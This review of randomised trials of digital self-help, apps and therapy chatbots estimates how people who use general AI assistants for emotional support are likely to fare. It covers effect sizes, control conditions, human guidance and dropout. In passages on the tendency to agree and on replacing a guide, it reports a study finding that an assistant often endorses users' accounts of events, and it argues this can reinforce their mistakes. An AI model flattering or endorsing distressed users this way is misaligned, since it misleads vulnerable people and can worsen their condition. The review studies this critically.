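# What digital mental health trials predict about general assistants used as therapists

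## How general assistants came to be used for emotional support, and how digital programmes are tested

General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI chat systems that companies sell for all kinds of tasks. People use them to draft emails, fix code and plan meals. Many also talk to them about low mood, anxiety, grief or a failing relationship, although the companies did not design them as treatments or test them as treatments before selling them.

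Researchers have meanwhile spent two decades testing online self-help courses, apps and purpose-built chatbots on people with similar troubles. They have measured how much users improve, how many stop and how many get worse. These results can be used to forecast how people who use general assistants will fare, but the forecast's reliability depends on how closely an assistant resembles what the researchers tested.

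### From online courses to open conversation

Many tested programmes draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that keep them unwell. CBT follows a set order and includes written exercises, which made it fairly easy to turn into a website. The online version, iCBT, is usually a fixed series of modules that users work through over several weeks.

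An unguided (or self-guided) programme is a digital self-help course or app that people use without human support on its therapeutic content, though they may get technical help, such as a password reset. In a guided programme, a person, often a clinician or coach, regularly supports the user.

A therapy chatbot is a chat program built to deliver psychological help. In a scripted (rule-based) chatbot, developers write the replies in advance and fixed rules pick among them. Woebot, a CBT chatbot, is a well-known example. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites a two-week randomised trial from 2017 in which Woebot's users reported fewer symptoms of depression. Generative chatbots instead compose their replies with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can respond to almost anything a person types.

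General assistants run on the same kind of model but are not designed to provide therapy. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, millions of people began using a chatbot for work or study that was also available at any hour. They could talk to it about their problems without first deciding to seek help, finding a programme and enrolling.

The differences show up in an ordinary week. Take a teacher with low mood and poor sleep:

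- With an unguided programme, the teacher opens the third of eight lessons on Monday, reads how avoidance feeds low mood, plans two walks and fills in a diary. If the fourth lesson stays unopened, nobody notices.
- With a guided programme, the lesson is the same, but on Thursday a coach reads the diary and writes back about the walk that did not happen.
- With a therapy chatbot, the teacher gets a prompt each morning and spends ten minutes on a short exercise in the form of a chat.
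- With a general assistant, the teacher drafts a worksheet on Monday, spends an hour on Tuesday night describing a humiliating staff meeting, and comes back on Friday to ask whether to resign. There is no lesson and no plan unless the teacher asks for one.

Some therapy chatbots also have human support staff, so a good trial result for one of these products is partly due to its staff. Kai.ai, which was tested in a randomised trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, has a human support team available around the clock and alerts the team to signs of acute distress or risk, according to a news release on EurekAlert!.

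### How many people do this, and who they are

The clearest recent figures come from an Israeli survey of 584 adults who already used generative AI, reported in *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues. The survey found that 29.3% had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. Distress was the main predictor of this use. People who worry about being abandoned also used AI more in this way, but their higher distress accounted for most of the link. People who avoid closeness used it less for support, even after the researchers allowed for distress.

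Reporters have rounded the first figure to a third of users, as Gawel (2026) did in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. The figure includes a good deal of casual use. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026), the researchers recruited from an online panel in November 2025 and counted anyone who had asked for such help even once. They did not measure whether the help benefited users.

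US estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI as a secret confidant*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of respondents used chatbots. One in ten of all adults, or about a fifth of chatbot users, used them for emotional support or advice, as did one in five adults under 30. Chi and colleagues cite a much higher estimate, nearly a quarter of all US adults, for "mental health support". The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap, and these figures allow little more precision than a range from a tenth to a quarter.

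The evidence is more consistent that people who are unwell are more likely to use AI for their mental health. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* reports that 18% of surveyed US college students had done so, and that those with more severe symptoms were more likely to have done so. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among surveyed US adults, and those with suicidal thoughts were also more likely to be heavy users.

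Gallup's youth study, published in November 2026, is the largest of these surveys and the least specific about therapy. It covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Advice could mean anything from revision tips to help with a break-up, so the 68% does not measure use for emotional support. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI use makes them lonelier, or something else causes both.

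Small percentages matter because general assistants have so many users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, for all purposes. If one in a hundred of them brought a personal problem to the assistant, that would be 12 million people a week, and a harm that affected one in a thousand of those would affect 12,000.

### How researchers test a programme

People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a month later whatever they did. Improvement among an app's users is therefore weak evidence that the app works. In a randomised trial, researchers assign each participant by chance to either the programme or a control condition, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Natural recovery should then be similar in both groups, and researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the programme if it is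 larger than chance would easily explain.

The control condition is what the comparison group gets, which may be a waiting list, usual care, an information page or another activity. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so a programme tends to look better against a waiting list than against an activity that takes the same time and attention. Participants in these trials usually know which group they are in and rate their own symptoms, so hope and disappointment can affect the scores.

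Many people who start a digital programme don't finish it. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who never opened the first lesson. If 40 of 100 users finish a course and improve by 6 points, while the other 60 quit early and improve by 2, counting only the finishers gives an average improvement of 6 points, but counting everyone gives 3.6. The method needs a final score for each person, and some people stop answering the study's questionnaires, which is called dropout. Dropout is different from non-use, which means no longer using the product. A person can abandon an app in the first week and still fill in every questionnaire. Researchers have to estimate missing final scores, and the more they estimate, the less reliable the result.

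Studies in this literature often use two short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 has seven questions about anxiety over the same period, scored the same way, for a total of 0 to 21. Higher scores on both mean worse symptoms, and 10 is a common threshold for moderate symptoms. The last PHQ-9 question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, so an automated study that includes it needs a plan for responding to participants who report such thoughts.

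Because trials use different questionnaires, researchers convert results to a common scale. They divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. This is the standardised effect, reported as Cohen's *d* or, with a slight correction for small samples, Hedges' *g*. Suppose 50 people get a programme, 50 go on a waiting list, and both groups start with an average PHQ-9 of 15. Eight weeks later the programme group averages 10 and the waiting group 12, with a standard deviation of 5:

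*d* = (12 − 10) / 5 = 0.4

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 means that about 66% of the programme group do better than the average person on the waiting list. Users of the programme improved by 5 points but would have improved by 3 without it, which is one reason their own reports of benefit cannot replace a trial. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the trial. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) runs from about 0 to 0.8. With 500 in each group, it narrows to between 0.27 and 0.53.

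Researchers often report an odds ratio for outcomes that either happen or do not, such as dropping out or getting worse. The odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. If 6 of 100 programme users get worse and 10 of 100 people on the waiting list do, the odds are 6/94 and 10/90, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.57. A value below 1 means the outcome was less common in the programme group.

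Survey researchers also use odds ratios. Ueda and colleagues found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI-based mental health support compared with people without such symptoms (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.15). If 30% of people without these symptoms used it, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that 42% of people with them did, so they would be about 40% more likely to use it rather than 71%.

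Single trials are often small, so researchers pool them in a meta-analysis. In an individual participant data meta-analysis, they pool each participant's record from many trials instead of just the published averages, so they can examine which people benefit and which get worse.

An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during a trial, whether or not the intervention caused it. Reliable deterioration is a worsening in one person's score that is too large to be measurement error. Emotional dependence means relying on the assistant for emotional needs and feeling distress when it is unavailable. Trials are poorly suited to detecting rare harms. If 300 people use a programme and none attempts suicide, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

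### What carries over to a general assistant, and what may not

Using trials of one product to predict the effects of another requires an assumption about why the first one works. If unguided courses help because people do the exercises, an assistant that sets no exercises should help less. If they help mainly because people put a trouble into words and get a calm response, an assistant could do as well or better. A trial that compares a whole course with a waiting list cannot distinguish between these explanations.

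The comparison with a waiting list is also a problem. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, nearly 60% of respondents said they would turn first to family with a mental health concern, and almost as many named friends. The benefit over a waiting list doesn't measure whether someone is better off talking to an assistant than to a friend.

General assistants still share some features with unguided programmes. Both are automated and available at any hour, so people can get help without an appointment. Both are private, which may attract people who would never visit a clinic. Both are cheap or free, so people lose little or no money by quitting, and the trials should therefore be informative about declining use. Neither involves a clinician, so nobody is in a position to notice that a user is getting worse. The case for applying trial results to general assistants is strongest for outcomes that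 depend on these features.

The assistant departs from the tested programmes in six other respects.

| Feature | Typical tested programme | General assistant | Outcome it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Fixed modules and exercises | None unless the user asks | Size of the benefit |
| End point | Last lesson or end of the study | None | Length of use; emotional dependence |
| Conversation | None, or within a set protocol | Free, on any subject | Benefit, through a better fit to the person; harm, through unplanned replies |
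| Memory | Progress and questionnaire scores | Often personal details from earlier chats | Continued use; attachment |
| Agreement | Content fixed in advance | Replies may endorse the user's view | Worsening; conflict with other people |
| Enrolment | Screening questions and exclusions | Open to nearly anyone | Rate of serious adverse events |

Several of these could help or harm users. Open-ended conversation may keep people using the assistant when they would have quit a course at the second lesson, but it can also let them go over the same grievance every night for months.

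The tendency to agree is the difference with the least precedent in the older trials, because a fixed lesson is the same whatever the reader believes about a spouse or a boss. To measure this tendency, Chi and colleagues took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and generated three replies to each with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna: one with no special instruction, one as a close friend and one as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies for comfort, for offering another way to see the situation, and for endorsing the poster's account of events or moral judgement of others.

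Each of the three components of comfort appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, and the components of endorsement appeared in 19% to 40%. Venting drew 0.31 standard deviations more endorsement than requests for advice. With the same model, the one-line friend instruction raised endorsement and reduced reframing, while the one-line therapist instruction did the opposite. Lay raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters identified, and they judged the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful. The study shows that endorsement occurs and is hard for users to spot, but it covers only first replies and followed no users over time, so it cannot show whether endorsement makes anyone worse.

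Screening matters most when trials measure serious harm. Self-help trials commonly exclude people at high risk of suicide or direct them to other care, and all participants have at least read a consent form and agreed to follow-up. General assistants don't screen their users, and more distressed people are the most likely to bring their troubles to them. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, suicidal thoughts were associated with heavy use of AI, with an odds ratio of 2.42 and a wide interval (1.49 to 3.95). A trial that excludes people at high risk of suicide may record few serious harms for that reason alone.

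## Randomised trials of self-help programmes with and without human support

General assistants come without a coach, so their closest precedent is the unguided programme. Unguided programmes help people a little on average, and the size of the benefit depends heavily on what the comparison group gets. Human support adds a small benefit, mostly for people with more severe depression.

### Unguided courses and apps

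Karyotaki, Riper and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy of Self-guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, pooled the individual records of 3,876 adults with symptoms of depression from 13 trials in six countries. The self-guided courses had 5 to 11 online sessions, and the comparison groups got usual care, a place on a waiting list, a neutral activity or nothing. In the trials that used the PHQ-9, participants started with an average score of 14.1, in the moderate range.

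After treatment, people who had the course reported fewer symptoms than the comparison groups, with a standardised effect of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). That is about 1.4 points on the PHQ-9, if the standard deviation is 5 points. About 61% of people offered the course would do better than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the course had no effect.

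The researchers also counted how many people responded, meaning their depression score fell by half. The odds of responding were 1.95 times as high with the course (1.52 to 2.50). If 20% of the comparison group responded, that would mean about 33% of the course group did. The researchers calculated that one more person responds for every eight offered a course.

The estimate is less certain because the researchers had to fill in final depression scores for the 27% of participants who gave none, although an analysis of people with complete data gave a similar result. Trials with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished, so the researchers used trim-and-fill, a method that checks for a lopsided spread of results and adds the trials that seem to be missing. On the published averages from all 16 eligible trials, this reduced the effect from 0.33 to 0.21. Because the added trials are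 hypothetical, 0.21 is a cautious estimate rather than a measured effect.

Karyotaki and colleagues found that age, sex, education, employment, relationship status, anxiety and initial severity made no significant difference to how well the courses worked. This is mildly encouraging for a product as widely used as a general assistant. However, most of these trials recruited volunteers from the community, and the participants' average age was 42.

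Trials of phone apps have found an average benefit of about the same size. In 2024, Linardon, Torous and colleagues pooled 176 trials in *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps*. The effect was 0.28 for depression, among 33,567 people, and 0.26 for generalised anxiety, among 22,394. Results were similar when they removed small trials and those at higher risk of bias. Apps had a very small effect on post-traumatic stress (0.12) and no significant effect on panic, though the evidence for both was weak.

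One of the larger single trials gives a similar figure. Kerber, Beintner and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, randomly assigned 1,045 German adults to usual care with or without MindDoc, an app that combines mood tracking, automated feedback and CBT exercises. After eight weeks the app group had a lower symptom burden than the control group, with an effect size of 0.28. The trial excluded people with severe symptoms, acute suicidality, or a history of psychosis, bipolar disorder or substance use disorder. It also excluded anyone in psychotherapy or planning to start it. The result therefore applies to only some of the people who use general assistants.

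Kulke and colleagues (2025) reviewed only apps that people used without any other therapy. According to *Standalone mental health apps improve symptoms*, a summary of their review, they pooled 72 trials with 21,702 participants and compared the apps with waiting lists, information, sham apps and other inactive controls. After correction for publication bias, the effects on depression and anxiety were small. The apps had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts, self-injury, alcohol misuse or smoking. People also bring these problems to general assistants, and the app trials are no reason to expect assistants to help with them.

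Some published averages are much higher. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mental Health App RCTs* reports an effect of 0.43 across 92 app trials. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* gives 0.62 for depression, but that figure covers digital treatment in general, not just unguided programmes. *The effectiveness of self-guided interventions in adults with depressive symptoms* (Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues, 2024) pooled 92 trials of self-help for depression, including books, websites and apps, and found an effect of 0.53.

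Tong and colleagues' estimate of 0.53 is less certain than its narrow confidence interval (0.45 to 0.61) suggests. Only 12 of the 92 trials were at low risk of bias, and those gave an effect of 0.43. Of three corrections for publication bias, trim-and-fill reduced the overall estimate to 0.29, another reduced it to 0.33, and the third left it at 0.52. Results varied so much between trials that the expected effect in a new trial ranged from slightly harmful (−0.16) to very large (1.22). Much of the gap between 0.53 and the lower estimates probably comes from the choice of control condition.

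### How the comparison group changes the result

Nearly half of the comparisons that Tong and colleagues pooled used a waiting list, and the effect in these was twice as large as in comparisons with usual care. Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, found an even wider gap. They combined the records of 8,107 people from 36 trials of guided and unguided iCBT and converted the depression scores to the PHQ-9 scale.

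| Comparison group | Self-help of all kinds, standardised effect (Tong and colleagues) | Unguided iCBT, advantage in PHQ-9 points (Karyotaki and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 0.71 (0.58 to 0.84) | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.2) |
| Usual care | 0.35 (0.23 to 0.48) | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.5) |
| Other, such as a neutral activity | 0.42 (0.28 to 0.55) | Not estimated separately |

The average scores in the 2021 analysis help explain the gap. Scores hardly changed for people on waiting lists, from 13.2 points to 12.0, but fell from 15.2 to 9.8 for people in usual care and from 14.2 to 9.2 for users of unguided courses. The researchers' model, which preserves the random comparisons within each trial, puts unguided courses 0.9 points ahead of usual care. The averages show a slightly larger improvement in usual care, 5.4 points against 5.0, but they come from different sets of trials.

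One explanation is that people on a waiting list put off trying to change because they expect treatment soon. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* supports this for psychotherapy in general. In its analysis, people on waiting lists improved less than people in usual care, even after adjustment for differences between the trials. Being on a waiting list may therefore slow people's improvement, which makes the treatment look better than it is.

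Some trials use sham apps as controls because any plausible product may raise hopes and give people something to do. Researchers make these digital placebos by removing the active part of an app or replacing it with something neutral, such as general health information. Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms*, pooled 30 trials with 5,680 participants and found that the placebo groups' PHQ-9 scores improved by 0.44 standard deviations. This figure measures change over time within the placebo groups, so it includes natural recovery and is not a benefit over doing nothing. A company could report a similar improvement among its own users without having an effective product.

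The same problem may explain why the app trials that Linardon and colleagues pooled gave larger effects when the control was inactive. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, notes this pattern and suggests a digital placebo effect as a possible reason.

Ordinary web content is an especially relevant comparison for general assistants, because many users would otherwise search the web or watch a video. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which people used either a purpose-built digital programme or a curated library of popular content like what they would find when looking for help online. The two groups' outcomes differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations. If that result holds more widely, an assistant could help its users, but only slightly more than what they would have found themselves.

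Usual care is a better benchmark for the forecast than a waiting list, because people who do not use an assistant can still see a doctor, talk to friends or read about their problem. Unguided courses had an advantage of 0.9 points over usual care, which is a standardised effect of only about 0.16 if the standard deviation is 5.5 points. The estimate of 0.35 by Tong and colleagues is about twice that, but it comes from a set of trials with more risk of bias.

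### The REEACT trial in British general practice

Gilbody and colleagues tested unguided courses as a health service would offer them. Their REEACT trial, published in 2015, enrolled 691 patients with depression in British primary care. All the patients could have usual care from a general practitioner, and some were also offered one of two CBT courses, the commercial Beating the Blues or the free MoodGYM. Neither course added a clear benefit to usual care. In their 2017 review, Karyotaki and colleagues list REEACT among the large trials that found no effect.

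REEACT's patients had more severe symptoms than those in many of the other trials. Their average PHQ-9 score at the start was 16.6 (Karyotaki et al., 2021), while the averages in two community trials of unguided courses were below 9. Patients under a GP's care can also get antidepressants or a referral to a therapist, so the courses were being compared with a fairly strong alternative. Many patients offered a course used little of it.

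How trials recruit participants probably matters as well. Someone who answers an advertisement for an online course already wants one, whereas a patient in a GP's surgery came for help in general. Tong and colleagues found an effect of 0.61 in trials that recruited from the community and 0.35 in trials that recruited from clinics.

People who talk to a general assistant about a problem have chosen to do so, which makes them more like the community volunteers, so REEACT may understate what they would gain. It is a better guide to what would happen if doctors or insurers began recommending assistants to patients already in treatment, and it suggests little or no extra benefit for them. REEACT is only one trial, though, and the 2021 analysis, which includes its patients, still finds a small average advantage over usual care.

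### How much a human guide adds

The guides in the 2021 analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues were professionals or trained laypeople. Only five trials compared guided and unguided courses directly, so the researchers used a network meta-analysis, which adds indirect comparisons. Compared with waiting lists, guided courses lowered PHQ-9 scores by 3.3 points more and unguided courses by 2.5 points more, so guided courses should lower scores by about 0.8 points more than unguided ones.

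With the direct comparisons included, the estimate was also 0.8 points (0.2 to 1.4), an effect size of about 0.15. In guided courses, 48% of people responded to treatment, compared with 37% in unguided ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, one more person would respond for about every nine given a guide.

The researchers found no evidence that the advantage of guided over unguided courses lasted to 6 or 12 months after people entered the trials, although only eight trials had data at each point. There was also less benefit to compare by then, because the lead of guided courses over usual care fell from 1.7 points after treatment to 1.1 at six months and 0.5 at twelve, when the confidence interval included zero. A guide may mainly help people recover sooner, which would still spare them weeks or months of depression.

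The benefit of a guide depended on how depressed people were at the start. For PHQ-9 scores from 5 to 9, a guide made little or no difference, although the intervals were wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit. The advantage appeared at scores of 10 and above and grew with severity. Among people with moderate symptoms, 46% responded with a guide and 39% without one, compared with 55% and 40% among those with moderately severe symptoms.

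This does not contradict the 2017 finding that initial severity made no difference to the effect of unguided courses. Those courses can give mildly and severely depressed people a similar advantage over a comparison group, while adding a guide helps severely depressed people more. A person with a score of 7 and a person with a score of 17 can both expect to gain from the same course, but the person with 17 would benefit more from having a guide.

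Research published since then mostly supports a small advantage for guided programmes, although much of it concerns other conditions. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders*, from 2025, pools ten trials that compared guided and unguided self-help directly. Guided versions did better by 0.26 (0.13 to 0.39), with consistent results across trials. This is stronger evidence than an indirect comparison, but people with eating disorders may need a guide for different reasons than people with depression.

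A guide may matter less for anxiety. Kerber and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the difference between guided and unguided programmes for anxiety disorders was not very large. In *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* (2025), the guided and unguided versions of a short programme both reduced GAD-7 scores by a large amount compared with a waiting list. Only the guided version also significantly improved sleep and depression. Using a waiting list probably overstates the effects of both versions, but it does not bias the comparison between them.

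Differences in guidance also make it hard to compare results over time. *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions* (2024), a review of meta-analyses, found somewhat smaller effects than an earlier edition. Part of the drop may come from including unguided programmes and active controls, so the courses themselves have not necessarily become less effective.

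### Why a guide might help

The best-known explanation is accountability, the theory that people do more of a course when they know that someone they respect will ask about it. Tong and colleagues link this theory to their finding that trials in which participants spoke to a person at the start, face to face or by telephone, had an effect of 0.59, compared with 0.41 in other trials. That contact was usually a screening interview rather than therapy, so a brief conversation might be enough to make people feel that somebody expects them to take part.

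The evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody randomly assigned participants to have an interview or not. Trials that interview people may also recruit more motivated participants or differ in other ways. Five trials of programmes on a computer in the same meta-analysis offer another clue. They had an unusually large effect of 1.04, and about half took place on site with research staff present.

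People in guided courses also tend to have higher adherence, meaning they complete more of the course. In the 2021 analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues, people completed 76% of the sessions on average in guided courses and 54% in unguided ones. In the 2017 analysis, those who completed more sessions ended up less depressed. Guides may therefore work by keeping people on the course, but the link could also arise because people who start to feel better find it easier to carry on and people who feel worse give up. Tong and colleagues found that longer courses did not have larger effects, so the number of sessions cannot be the only thing that matters.

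Encouragement seems to keep people on a course. In *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression*, Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues (2021) found that combined human and automated encouragement cut the odds of leaving treatment by about two thirds (odds ratio 0.32, 0.13 to 0.93). If 40% of people would otherwise leave, about 18% would leave with encouragement, though the interval runs from 8% to 38%.

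A guide can also correct misunderstandings. Suppose a course asks people to test the belief that their colleagues dislike them. One participant avoids everyone for a week and notes that nobody came over to talk. An automated course accepts the entry, but a guide who reads it can explain that the test was bound to confirm the belief and suggest a better one.

*Outcomes of Best-Practice Guided Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a meta-analysis by Leung and colleagues in which guides without clinical training did as well as clinicians, and both did better than no guide. Karyotaki and colleagues also found no strong evidence that the guides' qualifications mattered. These results weaken the case that guides help mainly through expert correction, because clinicians should then get better results than lay guides. But lay guides can still spot a simple mistake in an exercise, so correction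 may matter to some degree.

Researchers could separate the effects of correction and encouragement by comparing guides who discuss the exercises with people who only urge participants to keep going. The existing figures are too imprecise to show whether encouragement accounts for all of a guide's benefit, some of it or none. In the meta-analysis by Tong and colleagues, programmes with human encouragement but no therapeutic support had an effect of 0.62, compared with 0.47 for programmes with no support. The 0.15 gap is not statistically significant, but it is about as large as the whole advantage of guided over unguided iCBT.

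Finally, a guide may help by noticing that someone is getting worse and changing the plan, suggesting a doctor or calling for help. Guidance helps more in severe depression, which fits this explanation because more can go wrong for people who start out very unwell. It fits accountability equally well, because severe depression saps motivation and makes an outside push more valuable. Average symptom scores can't show which explanation is right. It is more useful to compare how many people got worse with and without a guide, and that comparison belongs with the trials' other data on harm.

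### Which parts of a course help

A guide works alongside a course, so the course's content also matters. Most iCBT programmes combine several techniques, and an ordinary trial tests them together. Furukawa and colleagues tried to estimate what each part contributes, using 76 trials with about 18,000 participants. They had individual records for 11,704 of these participants.

Component network meta-analysis makes use of the overlap between courses. Suppose one course has lessons, a thought diary and a plan of activities, and another has only the lessons and the diary. If people using the first course end up 2 points lower on the PHQ-9 and the trials are otherwise similar, researchers attribute the difference to activity planning. With enough overlapping courses, they can estimate the contribution of each part, provided that a part adds roughly the same amount whatever else the course contains.

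The most promising result was for behavioural activation, in which people plan activities that give them pleasure or a sense of achievement and do them even when they don't feel like it. Adding it to a course lowered PHQ-9 scores by a further 1.83 points (0.80 to 2.90), more than twice the benefit of adding a guide. Scores were 1.20 points higher (0.17 to 2.27) when a course included relaxation. The researchers call the evidence for both results suggestive, because participants rated their own symptoms and the trials varied a good deal.

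A newer analysis of apps seems to give a different result for relaxation. Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying what works in mental health apps*, coded 34 techniques in 169 trials and compared improvement in groups with and without each one. Groups with relaxation exercises improved more in depression and anxiety, but so did groups with nearly every other common technique. Apps that used more techniques also tended to do better.

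The findings probably disagree because the methods differ. In the app trials, 99 groups testing an app had relaxation exercises, but only 5 comparison groups did, so about two-thirds of the groups without relaxation were waiting lists, usual care or other controls. Much of the apparent benefit of relaxation could therefore be the benefit of having an app, and the same applies to the other techniques. Furukawa and colleagues designed their analysis to separate the effects of the parts of a package, which makes it the better guide to what relaxation adds for people with depression. It is less informative about anxiety, for which relaxation may well be useful.

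Both analyses support planning activities. In the study by Kraiss and colleagues, activity scheduling was among the techniques most strongly and consistently linked with improvement in depression. The technique depends on what people do after they close the app. A general assistant can draw up a good plan for a week of walks and phone calls if the user asks for one. But a user who describes a bad day and gets a sympathetic reply may feel better that evening without doing anything the trials link to improvement in depression.

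### Whether an assistant can take the guide's place

An assistant could plausibly do much of a guide's work. Guides in these trials often replied in writing after a delay, and many were students or trained laypeople. An assistant replies within seconds and can explain an exercise as many times as the user likes. If guides help mainly by answering questions and encouraging people to continue, the role doesn't require a clinical degree and may not require a human.

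Some trial results support this view. Tong and colleagues report that the component analysis found no significant difference in outcomes between automated and human encouragement. In their own analysis, programmes with automated encouragement had an effect of 0.56, close to the 0.62 for human encouragement. Linardon and colleagues found that apps with chatbot features had larger effects on depression than apps without them. That comparison is between different trials, so the chatbots may not have caused the difference, and they were part of apps built for mental health.

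The main objection is that guides in these trials supported people through a course, which a general assistant does not have. The 0.8-point advantage measures what a guide adds to lessons and exercises, not what the same guide would achieve through conversation alone. An assistant that helps someone through an existing iCBT programme would match the trials much more closely than one that a person talks to whenever something goes wrong.

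Accountability is also harder for a general assistant to reproduce. A coach who expects a diary on Thursday will notice if it does not arrive, and the participant knows this. A general assistant usually waits for the user to write first. Even if a company added reminders, people might mind ignoring a program less than letting a person down. The similar results for automated and human encouragement count against this worry, but participants in those trials had enrolled in a study and often spoken to its staff, so they may already have felt that somebody expected them to take part.

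An assistant has an advantage over a fixed lesson in correcting misunderstandings because it can respond to the details of what a person writes. But Chi and colleagues found that assistants sometimes endorse a user's account of events. The participant who avoided everyone for a week needs to hear that the test was flawed. An assistant that instead accepts the participant's conclusion does worse than the fixed lesson, because it reinforces the mistake.

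A guide often has several weeks of questionnaire scores and knows what the person was like at the start, and can compare these to notice if the person is getting worse. A general assistant does not normally give users the PHQ-9 every week or pass a worrying score to anyone. Some simpler products do part of this. MindDoc, the app that Kerber and colleagues tested, asks about symptoms every day and advises users to see a professional if they report a high symptom burden.

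The results for unguided programmes are the safer basis for a forecast. They suggest an average effect size for depression of roughly 0.15 to 0.35 compared with usual care. An assistant could do better if its conversation provides some of what a guide does, or worse because it offers no exercises unless the user asks for them. Adding the full advantage of guided programmes would be justified only if trials showed that an assistant produces it.

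The gap is likely to matter most for the most unwell people, who are also more likely than others to use AI for their mental health. In the iCBT trials, people with moderate to severe depression gained most from having a human guide.

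## Dropout and declining use

A guide may help mainly by keeping people in a programme. Without one, many users stop early, and outside trials most stop within a couple of weeks. This may be a less serious weakness of unguided programmes than it seems, because in a large Mexican trial users' gains lasted for months after most of them had stopped opening the app.

### Dropout, non-use and completion

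Suppose researchers offer an eight-lesson course to 100 people. Ninety open it, 55 finish the last lesson and 80 answer the final questionnaire. Dropout is 20%, because 20 people did not answer the questionnaire. Completion is 55%. Non-use includes the ten who never began and the 35 who stopped partway, though at least 25 of these 45 people still answered the questionnaire.

A low dropout rate can hide very low use. *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* reports that large proportions of participants barely used the apps, even in well-supported trials.

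Missing answers can also make a course look more or less effective than it was, and researchers cannot tell which from the answers they have. Suppose the 80 people who answered improved by 5 points on the PHQ-9 and the 20 who didn't answer stayed the same. The average improvement across all 100 is 4 points. If everyone on a waiting list answers and improves by 3 points, the course's true advantage is 1 point, but the available answers suggest 2. If the 20 missing people had instead recovered and lost interest, improving by 8 points on average, the true advantage would be 2.6 points.

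Companies' own user data are especially prone to this problem. *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App* reports significant improvements in depression, anxiety, life satisfaction and well-being, but only 787 of the 3,237 users repeated the questionnaires, so it is unknown whether the other 2,450 improved. The 787 had used the app for an average of 215 days, compared with 36 days for the others.

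Random assignment does not remove the problem if researchers leave dropouts out of the analysis. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 randomised trials and found that 16 analysed only the people who completed the study.

### Dropout in trials of apps and chatbots

Liu, Torous and colleagues pooled 79 randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2025. According to AJMC's *Addressing Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Mental Health Apps* (2025), 92.4% of participants opened the app at least once. Dropout was 18.6% by the end of the programme and 28.4% by later follow-ups. HCPLive (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues noted this is close to the rates in trials of face-to-face psychotherapy (about 17%) and medication (15% to 30%).

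Completion was less impressive, with about 62% of participants doing the minimum that their trial required. *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (Psychiatric News, 2025) notes that only a quarter of the trials reported this figure. Trials with poor completion may have been less likely to report it, so the true rate is probably lower.

Chatbot trials have similar dropout rates. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, pooled 41 trials, mostly of scripted chatbots, and found that 21.8% of chatbot users dropped out (95% confidence interval 16.7% to 27.4%). The rate was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. Gong and colleagues found an average dropout rate of 22% in their newer set of trials, in which completion ranged from 2.8% to 94% of users.

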